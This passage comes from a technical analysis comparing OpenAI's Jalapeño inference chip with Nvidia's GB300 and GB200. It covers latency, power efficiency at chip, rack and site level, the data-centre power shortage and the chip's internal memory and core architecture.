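| End-to-end latency | 5.99 s | about 3.6 s | about 1.65× |

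As expected, the GB300 gained a lot when nearly empty and little when full. Under the estimate, the neat result in the DeepSeek row also no longer holds, because 13,100 is slightly more than the 12,258 that Jalapeño reaches at 169 tokens a second per user.

Multi-token prediction would reduce the 104-fold lead even more. The GB300's fastest setting would be well above 169 tokens a second, so at 169 it could serve several users at once, with throughput much higher than 118. ServeTheHome's report has no new multiple for this comparison. The 1.5 and 2.2 figures are better for comparing Jalapeño, as tested, with a GB300 set up the way an operator would probably run it for DeepSeek. OpenAI showed no equivalent figures for GPT-OSS or Kimi.

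### The "2.1 to 4.1 times" claim

Besides the two ranges in the headlines, OpenAI's announcement gives Jalapeño's performance for "highly interactive workloads" as 2.1 to 4.1 times that of the comparison systems. It does not define "performance".

The 4.1 matches the ratio between the shortest times between tokens on DeepSeek, 1.43 milliseconds against 5.90. If the range covered that measure across the three models, it would start at 2.7, the figure for GPT-OSS, rather than 2.1, which does not appear in the appendix.

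The published number nearest to 2.1 is the 2.2-fold latency lead over the GB300 with multi-token prediction. The time between tokens in that comparison might well have been 2.1 times shorter. The range would then cover DeepSeek results with and without multi-token prediction on Nvidia's side. This is only a guess, and the 2.1 could also come from an intermediate point on one of the curves. Until OpenAI explains it, the four columns of the appendix are safer to quote, because each gives the two measurements behind its ratio.

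### What Jalapeño might gain from the same method

OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to help Jalapeño too. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's talk forecast a further three- to fivefold improvement in latency with no loss of throughput per kilowatt, but OpenAI has not published a measurement of this. It also spoke of less than a millisecond between tokens on frontier models at economical throughput. In the published results, only GPT-OSS, the smallest model, gets below a millisecond.

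If the forecast applied to DeepSeek's shortest time between tokens, that time would fall to between 0.29 and 0.48 milliseconds, or about 2,100 to 3,500 tokens a second for one user. The whole answer would speed up less, because the 0.22 seconds before the first token would stay the same. Decode would shrink from 1.43 seconds to between 0.29 and 0.48, so the total would fall from 1.65 seconds to between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 2.4 to 3.3 times faster.

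There is some reason for doubt, because the GB300's latency improved only about 1.65 times on this same model. To do much better, Jalapeño would need the large model to accept more of the drafted tokens, or would need to spend less time drafting and checking them. The eight tokens per pass on OpenAI's slide are the best case. Drafting also takes time, and because a full pass on Jalapeño is already so short, any fixed delay in drafting would cancel a larger share of the saving. OpenAI would answer that it designed the chip to keep such delays small. The small draft model has to run for one user at a time with almost no waiting, and OpenAI designed for drafting as a separate stage, alongside prefill and decode.

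Shan and colleagues apply the same factor of three to five to the cost of a token instead of latency. The two estimates are alternatives and should not be multiplied, because an operator can use each saved pass to answer users sooner or to serve more users, but not both.

If Jalapeño gained only as much as the GB300 did, its DeepSeek answer would take about 1 second, compared with 3.6 seconds on the GB300, and its latency lead would return to roughly 3.6 times. If OpenAI's forecast holds for decode, the lead would be five to seven times.

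## How much power does the chip save, and why does that matter?

Multiplying OpenAI's per-kilowatt figures by the chips' power ratings gives the output of a single package at peak throughput, in mixed tokens per second:

| Model | Jalapeño (700 W) | Nvidia package | Higher output |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 53,950 (GB200, 1,200 W) | Jalapeño, by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,750 | 16,490 (GB300, 1,400 W) | GB300, by 20% |
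| Kimi K2.5 | 12,740 | 16,610 (GB300, 1,400 W) | GB300, by 30% |

At full load, Jalapeño produces less output than the GB300 and leads in work per watt only because its rated power is lower. On DeepSeek R1, it does 83% of the GB300's work at half the rated power, which gives the 1.7-fold advantage in OpenAI's results (0.83 divided by 0.5). At the GB300's top speed per user, however, a Jalapeño package handles about 52 times as much text as a GB300 package.

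OpenAI argues that performance per unit of power is a more useful standard than performance per chip. Nvidia takes the same view in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, which calls power the "inescapable constraint" on AI infrastructure. But the choice of standard determines which chip looks better. A company with spare electricity and too few chips would get more DeepSeek tokens out of GB300s, while a company with too little electricity would prefer Jalapeño. That preference assumes that Jalapeño still saves power when the calculation includes everything else that needs it.

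### Rated power and actual draw

A chip's power rating, or thermal design power, is the most power it can draw continuously, and its cooling must be able to remove that much heat. Chips often draw less. OpenAI measured a sustained draw of at most 550 watts, or 79% of the rating, for Jalapeño on the test workloads.

Dividing Jalapeño's output by 550 watts instead of 700 would raise its lead on DeepSeek from 1.7 to 2.1 times. But this would set the actual draw of one chip against the maximum of the other, and Nvidia's chips may run below their ratings too. For a fair comparison, the lead at peak throughput is:

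lead = 0.83 × (GB300's actual draw ÷ Jalapeño's actual draw)

If the GB300 also drew 79% of its rating, about 1,100 watts, the lead would still be 1.7 times. If it drew 900 watts, the lead would fall to 1.4 times.

Some evidence comes from the H100, Nvidia's main chip in the generation before Blackwell. In measurements used by *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of energy efficiency in inference, a busy H100 drew about 86% of its rated power. No comparable power measurements had been published for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as of March 2026, so the study assumed the same percentage, with an error of 20% either way. If the GB300 also drew 86% of its rating, Jalapeño's lead would be about 1.8 times, or between 1.5 and 2.1 times with the same margin of error.

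The difference between a chip's rated power and the power it draws matters more when a system is handling few requests. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured Nvidia GPUs across 1,858 configurations and found that power rises with the number of requests a GPU handles at once. Power doesn't fall to zero between requests, because part of it is static, meaning the chip consumes it whether or not it is doing useful work. *The 1/W Law* puts an idle H100's draw at 43% of its rating.

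That affects the 104-fold lead on DeepSeek, which compares a GB300 system serving one user with Jalapeño chips serving many. Using rated power overstates both chips' consumption, but more so for the GB300 because it is less heavily loaded. If the GB300 drew 45% of its rated power, a slightly higher share than an idle H100 draws, and Jalapeño drew 550 watts, the lead in work per watt consumed would be about 60-fold.

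Measuring both systems on the same job would settle this. For *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure*, the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights ran DeepSeek R1 and other models on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which are closely related to the GB300's, and measured the power at the wall. SemiAnalysis is also extending InferenceX from rated power towards measured draw, according to its *Thermal design power*. In *Energy per token*, SemiAnalysis warns against mixing the two kinds of figure, since measurements from the chip's own sensors leave out the rest of the building.

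The electricity bill depends on how much power the chips actually draw, but engineers planning a site usually have to allow for the chips' rated power, in case they all run at full power at once. Operators can recover some of that reserve with software that moves power between chips as their needs change. Nvidia says its version lets an operator run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power budget. If that figure is accurate, Nvidia's customers can use the difference between rated and actual power as well as OpenAI can.

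### The whole rack

Chips need processors to run the surrounding software, switches to connect them, and equipment to convert the incoming power. In OpenAI's system, one rack holds 128 Jalapeño accelerator chips and a second holds the host processors. Shan and colleagues put the accelerator rack at 130 kilowatts. The host rack uses 31 kilowatts in production, although the site must be able to supply about 50. Together, the racks need 161 kilowatts in production, or about 1.26 kilowatts per Jalapeño chip, which is 1.8 times the chip's rating.

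Lenovo, which sells Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 rack, lists its power draw as 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Lenovo's guide to the rack's cooling gives nearly the same total, with liquid removing 118 kilowatts of heat and air removing 18. The rack includes its host processors, so it doesn't need a companion rack. Dividing 135 kilowatts among the 72 GPUs gives about 1.88 kilowatts each, or 1.3 times the GPU's rated power.

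These figures allow a calculation of work per kilowatt of rack power:

tokens per second per rack kilowatt = (tokens per second per chip × chips) ÷ rack power in kilowatts

For DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput:

- Jalapeño: 13,750 × 128 ÷ 161 = about 10,900
- GB300: 16,490 × 72 ÷ 135 = about 8,800

Jalapeño's lead shrinks from 1.7 times to 1.24. The lower figure is calculated from published power figures rather than measured, and it assumes that a full rack produces as much per chip as the tested systems did. Using the higher power figure for both systems, 180 kilowatts for the Jalapeño pair and 155 for the GB300, gives 1.28. Combinations that treat the two systems differently give 1.1 to 1.4.

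The same method works for the other models. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), Spencer and Singh (2026) put a Blackwell rack at 130 kilowatts. The first row of the table uses that figure for the GB200.

| Jalapeño's output at peak, relative to Nvidia's | Per package | Per kilowatt of rated chip power | Per kilowatt of rack power (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
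| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 1.11× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 0.83× | 1.7× | 1.24× |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 0.77× | 1.5× | 1.14× |

The lead shrinks because the surrounding equipment's power doesn't fall with the chip's. That equipment adds about 560 watts per 700-watt Jalapeño, including some 240 watts in the host rack, and about 475 watts per 1,400-watt GB300. Halving the chip's power therefore saves much less than half the system's power.

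The comparison is slightly unfair to Jalapeño. Its accelerator rack contains the switches that connect it to other racks, while the GB300's equivalent switches are outside its rack and don't count towards the 135 kilowatts. The 130-kilowatt figure may also assume that every chip draws its full 700 watts. At 550 watts per chip, the two Jalapeño racks would need about 142 kilowatts, and their lead on DeepSeek would be 1.4 times if the GB300 rack still drew its full rating.

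A revised version of the chip, B0, is already being manufactured, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do roughly 25% more work per watt. The benefit to the rack depends on whether that gain comes as higher output or lower power. If the chip produces 25% more output at 700 watts, the lead per rack kilowatt rises to about 1.55x. If it produces the same output at 560 watts, the lead rises only to about 1.4x, because the switches and host processors still need as much power as before.

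### Power from the utility

The charts by Shan and colleagues, in which Jalapeño beat Blackwell almost everywhere, count all the power a data centre takes from its utility, not just the power its racks use. SemiAnalysis' page on the NVIDIA GB300 puts this total at 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, which is 13% more than the GPU's share of Lenovo's rack figure. If Jalapeño's racks were in an equally efficient building, each chip would need about 1.42 kilowatts, and its lead on DeepSeek would stay at 1.24 times.

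With multi-token prediction, the GB300's estimated peak is about 13,100 tokens per second per kilowatt of chip power. That would reduce Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt of rack power to about 1.1 times, a difference well within the uncertainty of the power figures. When both systems are full, a GB300 that uses multi-token prediction may be nearly as efficient on DeepSeek as Jalapeño without it.

Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt on GPT-OSS was nearly double the GB200's best, compared with 1.6 times in the table. The difference could come from the power they assigned to each system. For example, leaving out Jalapeño's host rack would give a ratio just under 2. It could also come from comparing the chips at the same speed per user, whereas the table compares them at their own peaks.

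None of this changes the conclusion much away from the peak. Comparing rack power instead of chip power reduces every DeepSeek ratio by about a quarter, so Jalapeño's 104-fold lead at the GB300's top speed becomes about 78-fold on rated power. Jalapeño's power savings are still modest when users can wait and large when they need fast answers.

Chung and colleagues' results are a reason not to apply a single ratio to every model. They compared the B200 with the older H100 at equal limits on the wait between tokens. In the median case, the B200 used 35% less energy per token, but individual results ranged from 82% less to 53% more. The H100 sometimes used less energy when the limit was tight, because a larger group of H100s could share the work. The Jalapeño comparison covers three models at one request size, which is a small sample by comparison.

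### Why data centres run short of power

An operator can buy more chips in months, but getting more electricity can take years. Spencer and Singh report that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, while a data centre takes one or two years to build. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a newly ordered gas turbine can take about five.

In Texas, requests from large electricity users to connect to the grid rose from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. Data centres accounted for around three quarters of the requests in December 2024. The Texas grid's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply in several places, but the grid operator still has to study every request. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand,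 and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 gigawatts. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for connections, including wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

Cooling also limits how many chips a site can run on a given grid connection, because it uses part of the power. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. According to Spencer and Singh, the best large sites achieve 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. With the same grid connection, a site at 1.2 has a third more power for its computers than a site at 1.6. That is larger than Jalapeño's 1.24-times gain on DeepSeek, but most of it depends on decisions that designers make before construction,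 such as the location and the type of cooling.

Backup power also limits how many chips a data centre can run. Data centres typically aim to be available at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Even good grids can't guarantee that, so operators install batteries for the first moments of a power cut and generators for the rest. Adding chips beyond the planned load means adding more backup and cooling.

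Many American developers now want to generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas, to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Shan and colleagues cite xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which relies heavily on its own generation because its grid connection lags far behind. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, so Spencer and Singh calculate that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to be as reliable as one on the grid. They estimate that electricity from the less reliable turbines costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States. Large industrial users in Texas or Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power.

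Turbines also respond slowly. In one case that Spencer and Singh cite, the power draw of a block of AI training computers jumped from 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the type developers favour takes about five minutes to go from start-up to full output, so the site needs batteries to cover sudden changes.

The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of on-site power projects for data centres. As of February 2026, construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity, and about 5% was complete. Turbines are scarce, so generating power on site may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

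Shan and colleagues say that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. They also quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told an audience in 2026 that for a company with a gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue".

Like power, high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, and has been since late 2025. Both Jalapeño and Nvidia's GPUs need it. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who expect the shortage to last at least until late 2027 and estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. A shortage of chips would favour the GB300, which did more work per package on DeepSeek and Kimi.

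### What 100 megawatts can feed

Shan and colleagues give 100 megawatts as OpenAI's next deployment goal for Jalapeño. The number of chips that such a site could hold depends on what the calculation includes:

| What the power has to cover | Jalapeño, kW per chip | Chips on 100 MW | GB300, kW per GPU | GPUs on 100 MW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip packages only | 0.70 | 142,900 | 1.40 | 71,400 |
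| Complete racks | 1.26 | 79,500 | 1.88 | 53,300 |
| Racks, cooling and losses | 1.42 | 70,300 | 2.12 | 47,200 |

The last row is the realistic one for a site with a 100-megawatt grid connection, although Jalapeño's 1.42 kilowatts is an estimate that assumes the same cooling overhead as the GB300. About half of the site's power would go to the Jalapeño chips themselves, compared with about two thirds at a GB300 site. Chung and colleagues report that AI accelerators usually account for 50% to 70%.

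At peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, the Jalapeño site would handle about 967 million mixed tokens a second and the GB300 site about 778 million. At 9,000 tokens per request, that is about 107,000 requests a second for the Jalapeño site and 86,000 for the GB300 site. The Jalapeño site would need more room, with about 1,100 racks instead of 655, but that is acceptable for a company limited by electricity rather than floor space.

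The extra 21,000 requests a second are worth far more than any saving on the electricity bill. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, according to Spencer and Singh. At that price, a 100-megawatt site would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, little more than 1% of the cost of building it. If OpenAI used Jalapeño to do the same work as a 100-megawatt GB300 site, it would save about $10 million a year in electricity. To match the output of a 100-megawatt Jalapeño site with GB300s, it would need another 24 megawatts, which would cost about $1 billion to build and might take years to connect.

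These totals assume that both sites are always full, and real ones are not. Spencer and Singh report that large data centres examined by the Electric Power Research Institute used 75% of their grid capacity on average over a year. Energy use also depends heavily on how the operator runs the chips. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, far more than the difference between Jalapeño and the GB300 at peak, so a badly run Jalapeño site could easily use more energy per token than a well-run GB300 site. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) also notes that the same AI cluster can deliver very different amounts of work depending on how its operator configures and uses it.

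### Does a more efficient chip save energy?

Jalapeño could produce the same DeepSeek output as the GB300 site with about 80 megawatts instead of 100, a saving of about 20%. Based on chip ratings alone, the saving looks like 40%, which is what a reader might infer from OpenAI's 1.7 figure.

A company that is short of power has little reason to leave 20 megawatts unused. It can fill the site with more chips and sell the extra tokens, so its consumption stays the same and its output rises by 24%. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, cancelling part or all of the saving. Here the rebound would be 100%. The grid connection prevents the site from using more power than before, but the rebound could exceed 100% later. If each megawatt earns more, the operator can pay more for the next one and build sites that would not have been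 worthwhile before. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when efficiency raises total consumption.

OpenAI seems to expect demand to grow. It says that getting more work from the same power will help it "serve more demand" and that revenue could grow faster than costs. Friar describes a cycle in which better hardware and models lead to better products, which increase demand and usage. Neither OpenAI nor Friar presents the chip as a way for the company to use less electricity.

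Recent history fits that expectation. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The agency expects electricity use by all data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, even after accounting for large improvements in efficiency.

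Part of the reason is that people ask models to do harder things. Chung and colleagues found that, on the B200, answering a difficult science question with lengthy reasoning used an average of 4,625 joules, compared with 184 for a conversational answer. If only one in twenty conversational requests became a reasoning request, average energy per request would more than double, an increase several times larger than Jalapeño's saving. Agents can increase energy use further, since they can make many requests for one task and keep working when nobody is waiting for them.

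These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. AI became much more capable over the same period, and people might have used it more even if the energy per task had stayed the same. In that case, consumption would have risen faster without the efficiency improvements. Spencer and Singh include a scenario like this, in which demand for AI follows the agency's central projection but better models and software reduce the electricity it needs. They assume that cheaper AI doesn't attract extra use, so the scenario can't be used to estimate how large the rebound would be.

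Jalapeño may not save much energy on ordinary chat. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If each were as large as a request in OpenAI's test, and DeepSeek answered them all at peak throughput, switching from GB300 racks to Jalapeño would save about 200 joules per request, or less than 6 megawatts on average over a day. Spencer and Singh similarly calculate that even 10 billion queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres consume now. They infer that most of the planned capacity must be for heavier work, such as agents, video and training. Jalapeño could save more on agents than on chat, but it doesn't train models, so it can't reduce the energy used for training.

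Everything so far assumes that electricity is the scarcest input, but chips could be scarcer while memory is short and Jalapeño production is still growing. In that case, the efficiency gain could reduce electricity consumption. With 50,000 packages of either kind, a Jalapeño site would need about 71 megawatts and a GB300 site 106, although the Jalapeño site would produce 17% fewer DeepSeek tokens at full load. But OpenAI plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators, so it would probably use the 35 megawatts saved for those.

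## What inside the chip makes it fast?

On DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño chip does most of a GB300's work at half the rated power and produces tokens for a single user about four times as fast. Newer memory helps, and so does OpenAI's arrangement of the chip's cores and memory, which is quite different from a GPU's.

### The specification

Jalapeño does its arithmetic on one large piece of silicon, the compute die. The die is about as big as the area a lithography machine can expose at a time (the "reticle", roughly 26 by 33 millimetres). Shan and colleagues report that TSMC makes the die in N3P, a 3-nanometre process, and that a separate chiplet handles the connections to other chips and to the host. A die this large often has a flaw, so OpenAI designed it to work with some cores or memory channels switched off.

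The package OpenAI showed in June has six memory modules around the die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor*. The modules are HBM4, the newest generation of stacked high-bandwidth memory. Each has 2,048 data pins, and at 10 gigabits a second per pin, the six together deliver 15.4 terabytes a second. The GB300 uses the previous generation, HBM3E.

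| | Jalapeño | GB300 (one GPU package) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC N3P | TSMC 4NP |
| Memory | 216 GiB (232 GB) | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 15 petaflops |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 22 TB/s | 5.7 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic per kilowatt | 19 petaflops | 11 petaflops |

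Per watt of rated power, Jalapeño has 1.8 times the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic throughput and almost four times its memory bandwidth.

Jalapeño's balance of compute and memory bandwidth suits decode. It can do about 870 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with 1,875 for the GB300. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs two operations per token, so a byte requires four operations for every token in the batch. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a batch of about 220 tokens on Jalapeño and about 470 on the GB300. Below those sizes, memory bandwidth limits each chip.

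Mixture-of-experts models raise those thresholds a lot. DeepSeek R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. To give each expert 220 tokens on Jalapeño, a batch would need about 7,000 tokens. The equivalent batch on the GB300 is about 15,000. Batches are rarely that large during decode, so more arithmetic units would mostly have sat idle.

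Jalapeño is weaker at 8-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report lists 3.4 petaflops in MXFP8, a quarter of the chip's 4-bit speed. The report lists 10 petaflops for the GB300, but that figure from Nvidia assumes a shortcut that skips some zeros. Without the shortcut, the GB300 reaches about 5, and Jalapeño's lead in arithmetic per watt would shrink from 1.8 times in 4-bit to 1.4 times in 8-bit. The design therefore relies partly on models continuing to work well in four bits.

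### A0 and B0

OpenAI ran the benchmarks on A0, but the 13.4-petaflop figure is for the revised chip, B0, according to Shan and colleagues. The specification slide that ServeTheHome described gives the figure without naming a revision. Dividing A0's benchmark results by B0's 13.4 petaflops therefore probably understates how busy the chip was.

A faster clock can explain only a little of the 25% gain in work per watt forecast for B0. The chips in OpenAI's laboratory run at 1.70 gigahertz, and its engineers said at the conference that they plan to reach 1.80, an increase of 6%. If that increase comes with B0, the rest of the gain must come from lower power or fewer wasted cycles, and OpenAI has not said which.

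The new revision also improves on A0's limited tracing. Tracing records what the chip does while a program runs, so engineers can find where the program stalls, which matters a great deal on this chip.

### A ceiling far above any measured speed

In its talk, OpenAI pointed out that memory bandwidth alone would allow far higher speeds than any real system reaches. The calculation needs one line:

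highest tokens per second for one user = chips × bandwidth per chip ÷ bytes read per token

ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI put the theoretical speed of 128 chips at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second without speculative decoding and 5,000 to 10,000 with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system runs well below both ranges. *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the Inference Chip"), an analysis by the AI infrastructure engineer zartbot, puts B300-class systems at 100 to 200 tokens a second, about a tenth of the theoretical speed.

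OpenAI's ceiling is low for a mixture-of-experts model. Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report explains the calculation using a system that reads an entire trillion-parameter model, or half a terabyte at four bits per parameter, for every token. A system comes close to doing that when its many users together need all the experts, but a single user needs only the active ones.

DeepSeek R1's 37 billion active parameters take up 18.5 gigabytes at four bits. The table covers both set-ups that OpenAI may have used for its fastest result, and it assumes eight GPUs for the GB300.

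| DeepSeek R1, one user | Combined bandwidth | Time to read 18.5 GB | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 Jalapeño chips | 123 TB/s | 0.15 ms | 6,660 | 700 | 11% |
| 32 Jalapeño chips | 493 TB/s | 0.04 ms | 26,600 | 700 | 3% |
| 8 GB300 GPUs | 64 TB/s | 0.29 ms | 3,460 | 169 | 5% |

Eight Jalapeño chips could read all the weights needed for a token in 0.15 milliseconds, but they take 1.43 milliseconds to produce one. The KV cache doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek compresses its keys and values, and the cache for a 9,000-token request adds only about 0.6 gigabytes. The runs may have used more than four bits for some weights, but even if every weight took eight, reading them would limit the speed to about 3,300 tokens a second, and Jalapeño would still reach only a fifth of that.

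In June, OpenAI promised "realized utilization much closer to theoretical peak performance". For a single user on DeepSeek, Jalapeño uses about twice as large a share of its bandwidth as the GB300 does, if both run on eight chips. Nearly 90% of Jalapeño's bandwidth is still unused.

### Where the time goes

A model's layers run one after another, so dividing the shortest time between tokens by the number of layers shows how long each layer takes:

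| One user | Layers | Weights read per layer | Jalapeño, time per layer | Nvidia system, time per layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 36 | 70 MB | 19 µs | 52 µs |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 61 | 300 MB | 23 µs | 97 µs |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 61 | 260 MB | 24 µs | 90 µs |

Jalapeño has to read more than four times as much weight data for a layer of DeepSeek R1 as for a layer of GPT-OSS, yet the DeepSeek layer takes only about a fifth longer. The difference would be far larger if reading the weights took most of the time. On eight chips, the reading should take about 2.5 of the DeepSeek layer's 23 microseconds. Most of the other 20 or so seems to be a fixed overhead for every layer, whatever its size. Some of that overhead is communication between chips, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

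OpenAI's explanation starts with long paths between memory and the arithmetic units, which delay data and leave the units stalled until it arrives. zartbot argues that engineers should treat this stalling as a third condition alongside "compute-bound" and "memory-bound". In a stalled chip, neither the arithmetic units nor the memory is near its limit.

The paths in a GPU are long partly because its memory is unified, so any core can read any address. Requests travel to memory through a large shared cache, called L2, which Nvidia has split into parts since its Ampere generation. According to zartbot, crossing from one part to another adds 200 clock cycles on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and nearly 400 on Blackwell, which has two dies and four cache parts. Many cores also use the same routes at once, and zartbot notes that requests can spend far longer queuing than in transfer.

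Synchronisation adds further delays. When one core needs a result from another, the result must be complete and visible in memory before the core reads it. Programs ensure this with a fence, an instruction that holds a core back until earlier memory operations have finished. Cores in a GPU run independently and become ready at unpredictable times, so a fence that covers the whole chip has to wait for the slowest one. Communication with other chips can also be delayed if hundreds of cores have to queue for a few central units that send data.

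GPUs normally hide these waits by keeping many groups of threads ready to run. When one group stalls, the core switches to another. This works very well with hundreds of users, but a single user provides too little independent work to switch to, so the core waits out the delays in full, 61 times per token on DeepSeek.

### Sixty-four slices

OpenAI's main remedy was to shorten the path to memory. Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own portion of HBM. Each core slice has about 3.4 gibibytes of memory and can read from it at 240 gigabytes a second. The chip's six HBM4 modules have 32 channels each, which gives every slice three channels. This layout is called NUMA, for non-uniform memory access, because a core reaches nearby memory faster than distant memory. According to zartbot, Jalapeño has no L2 cache.

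This helps only if the software has already put the right data in each slice. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, or about 0.66 gigabytes per slice when spread evenly over the 512 slices of an eight-chip tray. That leaves most of each slice's memory for the KV cache, and each slice can multiply its own share of the weights without fetching any from elsewhere.

The slices still have to combine their results. If each one multiplies part of a matrix, the full answer is often the sum of the partial answers. Operations in which many cores contribute to one result or receive the same data are called collectives, and Jalapeño has a dedicated low-latency network for them. Shan and colleagues explain that this is practical because, with careful placement, most synchronisation follows a few patterns known in advance and can overlap with arithmetic. A collective over this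 network can therefore replace many of the general-purpose fences that slow GPUs down here.

A second, more flexible on-chip network carries data between slices when the fast path isn't suitable, and connects to the links between Jalapeño and other chips. According to Shan and colleagues, the simpler memory system and on-chip network save a lot of power as well as time. OpenAI also saves power by switching off units that a phase doesn't need, which matters because prefill and decode share the same chips.

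Time per layer gives a rough idea of how much the layout contributes. On DeepSeek, the GB300 takes about 73 microseconds longer per layer than Jalapeño. With eight chips on each side, Jalapeño's faster memory accounts for only about 2 microseconds of that gap. Nearly all the rest comes from Jalapeño spending less time waiting. The published results don't show how much of that waiting OpenAI removed in hardware and how much in software, and Nvidia can still improve its own software.

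The layout seems to matter less at full load, where there is little sign that Jalapeño keeps its arithmetic units much busier than the GB300 does. Counting two operations per active parameter, the peak results on DeepSeek correspond to about 1.0 petaflop for Jalapeño and 1.2 for the GB300, or about 8% of each chip's rated 4-bit arithmetic. This count leaves out attention, and A0's percentage would be somewhat higher if its rated peak is below 13.4 petaflops.

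### One decode step inside a slice

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying a list of numbers that represents the current token by large matrices of weights. Jalapeño does this in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. The array is "weight-stationary", meaning that each unit holds one weight while the token's numbers stream past. If a unit holds the weight 5 and the number 3 arrives, it adds 15 to a running sum, then passes on the 3 and the new sum. The finished sums come out at the edge of the grid. Google's TPUs work similarly.

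TechInsights, which bases its description on OpenAI's patents, says this saves power because the weights load once and stay in place. The 13.4 petaflops works out to roughly 60,000 multiplications per slice in each clock cycle, so eight chips can hold about 30 million weights in their arrays at once. DeepSeek uses 37 billion for each token, so the weights stay only briefly and the arrays must reload more than a thousand times. The saving is large during prefill, when thousands of tokens stream past each weight before it is replaced. During decode for a single user, each weight is used only once before it is replaced. Keeping weights in place therefore helps mainly with long prompts and large batches, and does little to explain the 700 tokens a second.

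The other parts of a slice handle the work around the matrix multiplication. Vector units apply the same operation to many 32-bit numbers at once. Scalar units work on single values, such as memory addresses and loop counters. For one layer of DeepSeek R1, a decode step runs roughly like this:

1. The token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers, reaches the slices. Each slice has already begun to fetch its share of the attention weights.
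2. The matrix engine multiplies the state by those weights to produce the token's query, key and value. The new key and value go into the KV cache.
3. The slices compare the query with the cached keys. Vector units turn the scores into proportions, and the slices use these to combine the cached values.
4. The collective network adds up the partial results, and the chips exchange theirs.
5. A small part of the model, the router, picks eight experts. Each slice fetches its share of their weights and multiplies again.
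6. The slices and chips combine their results once more, and the next layer begins.

An expert in DeepSeek R1 has about 44 million weights, or 22 megabytes. Dividing it among 512 slices leaves only 43 kilobytes each, which a slice can read in 0.18 microseconds, or about 300 clock cycles. A single crossing between parts of Blackwell's cache adds more cycles than that. Dividing a model among more chips shortens the reads but not the fixed delays, so the delays soon take up most of the time.

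### A cache instead of a scratchpad

Jalapeño's cores also differ from those of most AI accelerators in how they get data from memory. In the usual design, each core has a scratchpad, a small, fast memory that the program manages itself. The program uses a copying unit to fetch a block of weights, waits at a barrier until the block arrives, then does the arithmetic while the next block is being fetched. The timing is fairly predictable, but each barrier adds a small delay that hardly matters for large blocks but does matter for 43-kilobyte pieces.

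Jalapeño uses an L1 cache, which automatically keeps recently fetched data close to the core. It also uses out-of-order execution, a technique from ordinary computer processors. If an instruction is waiting for data, the core carries on with later instructions that don't depend on it. Suppose a core needs weight A for one multiplication and weight B for the next, and B arrives first. The core can do B's multiplication while it waits for A, whereas an in-order core would wait for A before doing either.

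CPU designers have worked for decades to make a single sequence of instructions run quickly, and zartbot argues that producing one user's tokens is essentially the same problem. GPU designers instead used most of their transistors for arithmetic. Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI's choice as a large departure from other accelerators, and expect it to bring real programs closer to the chip's limits when each core has little work to do.

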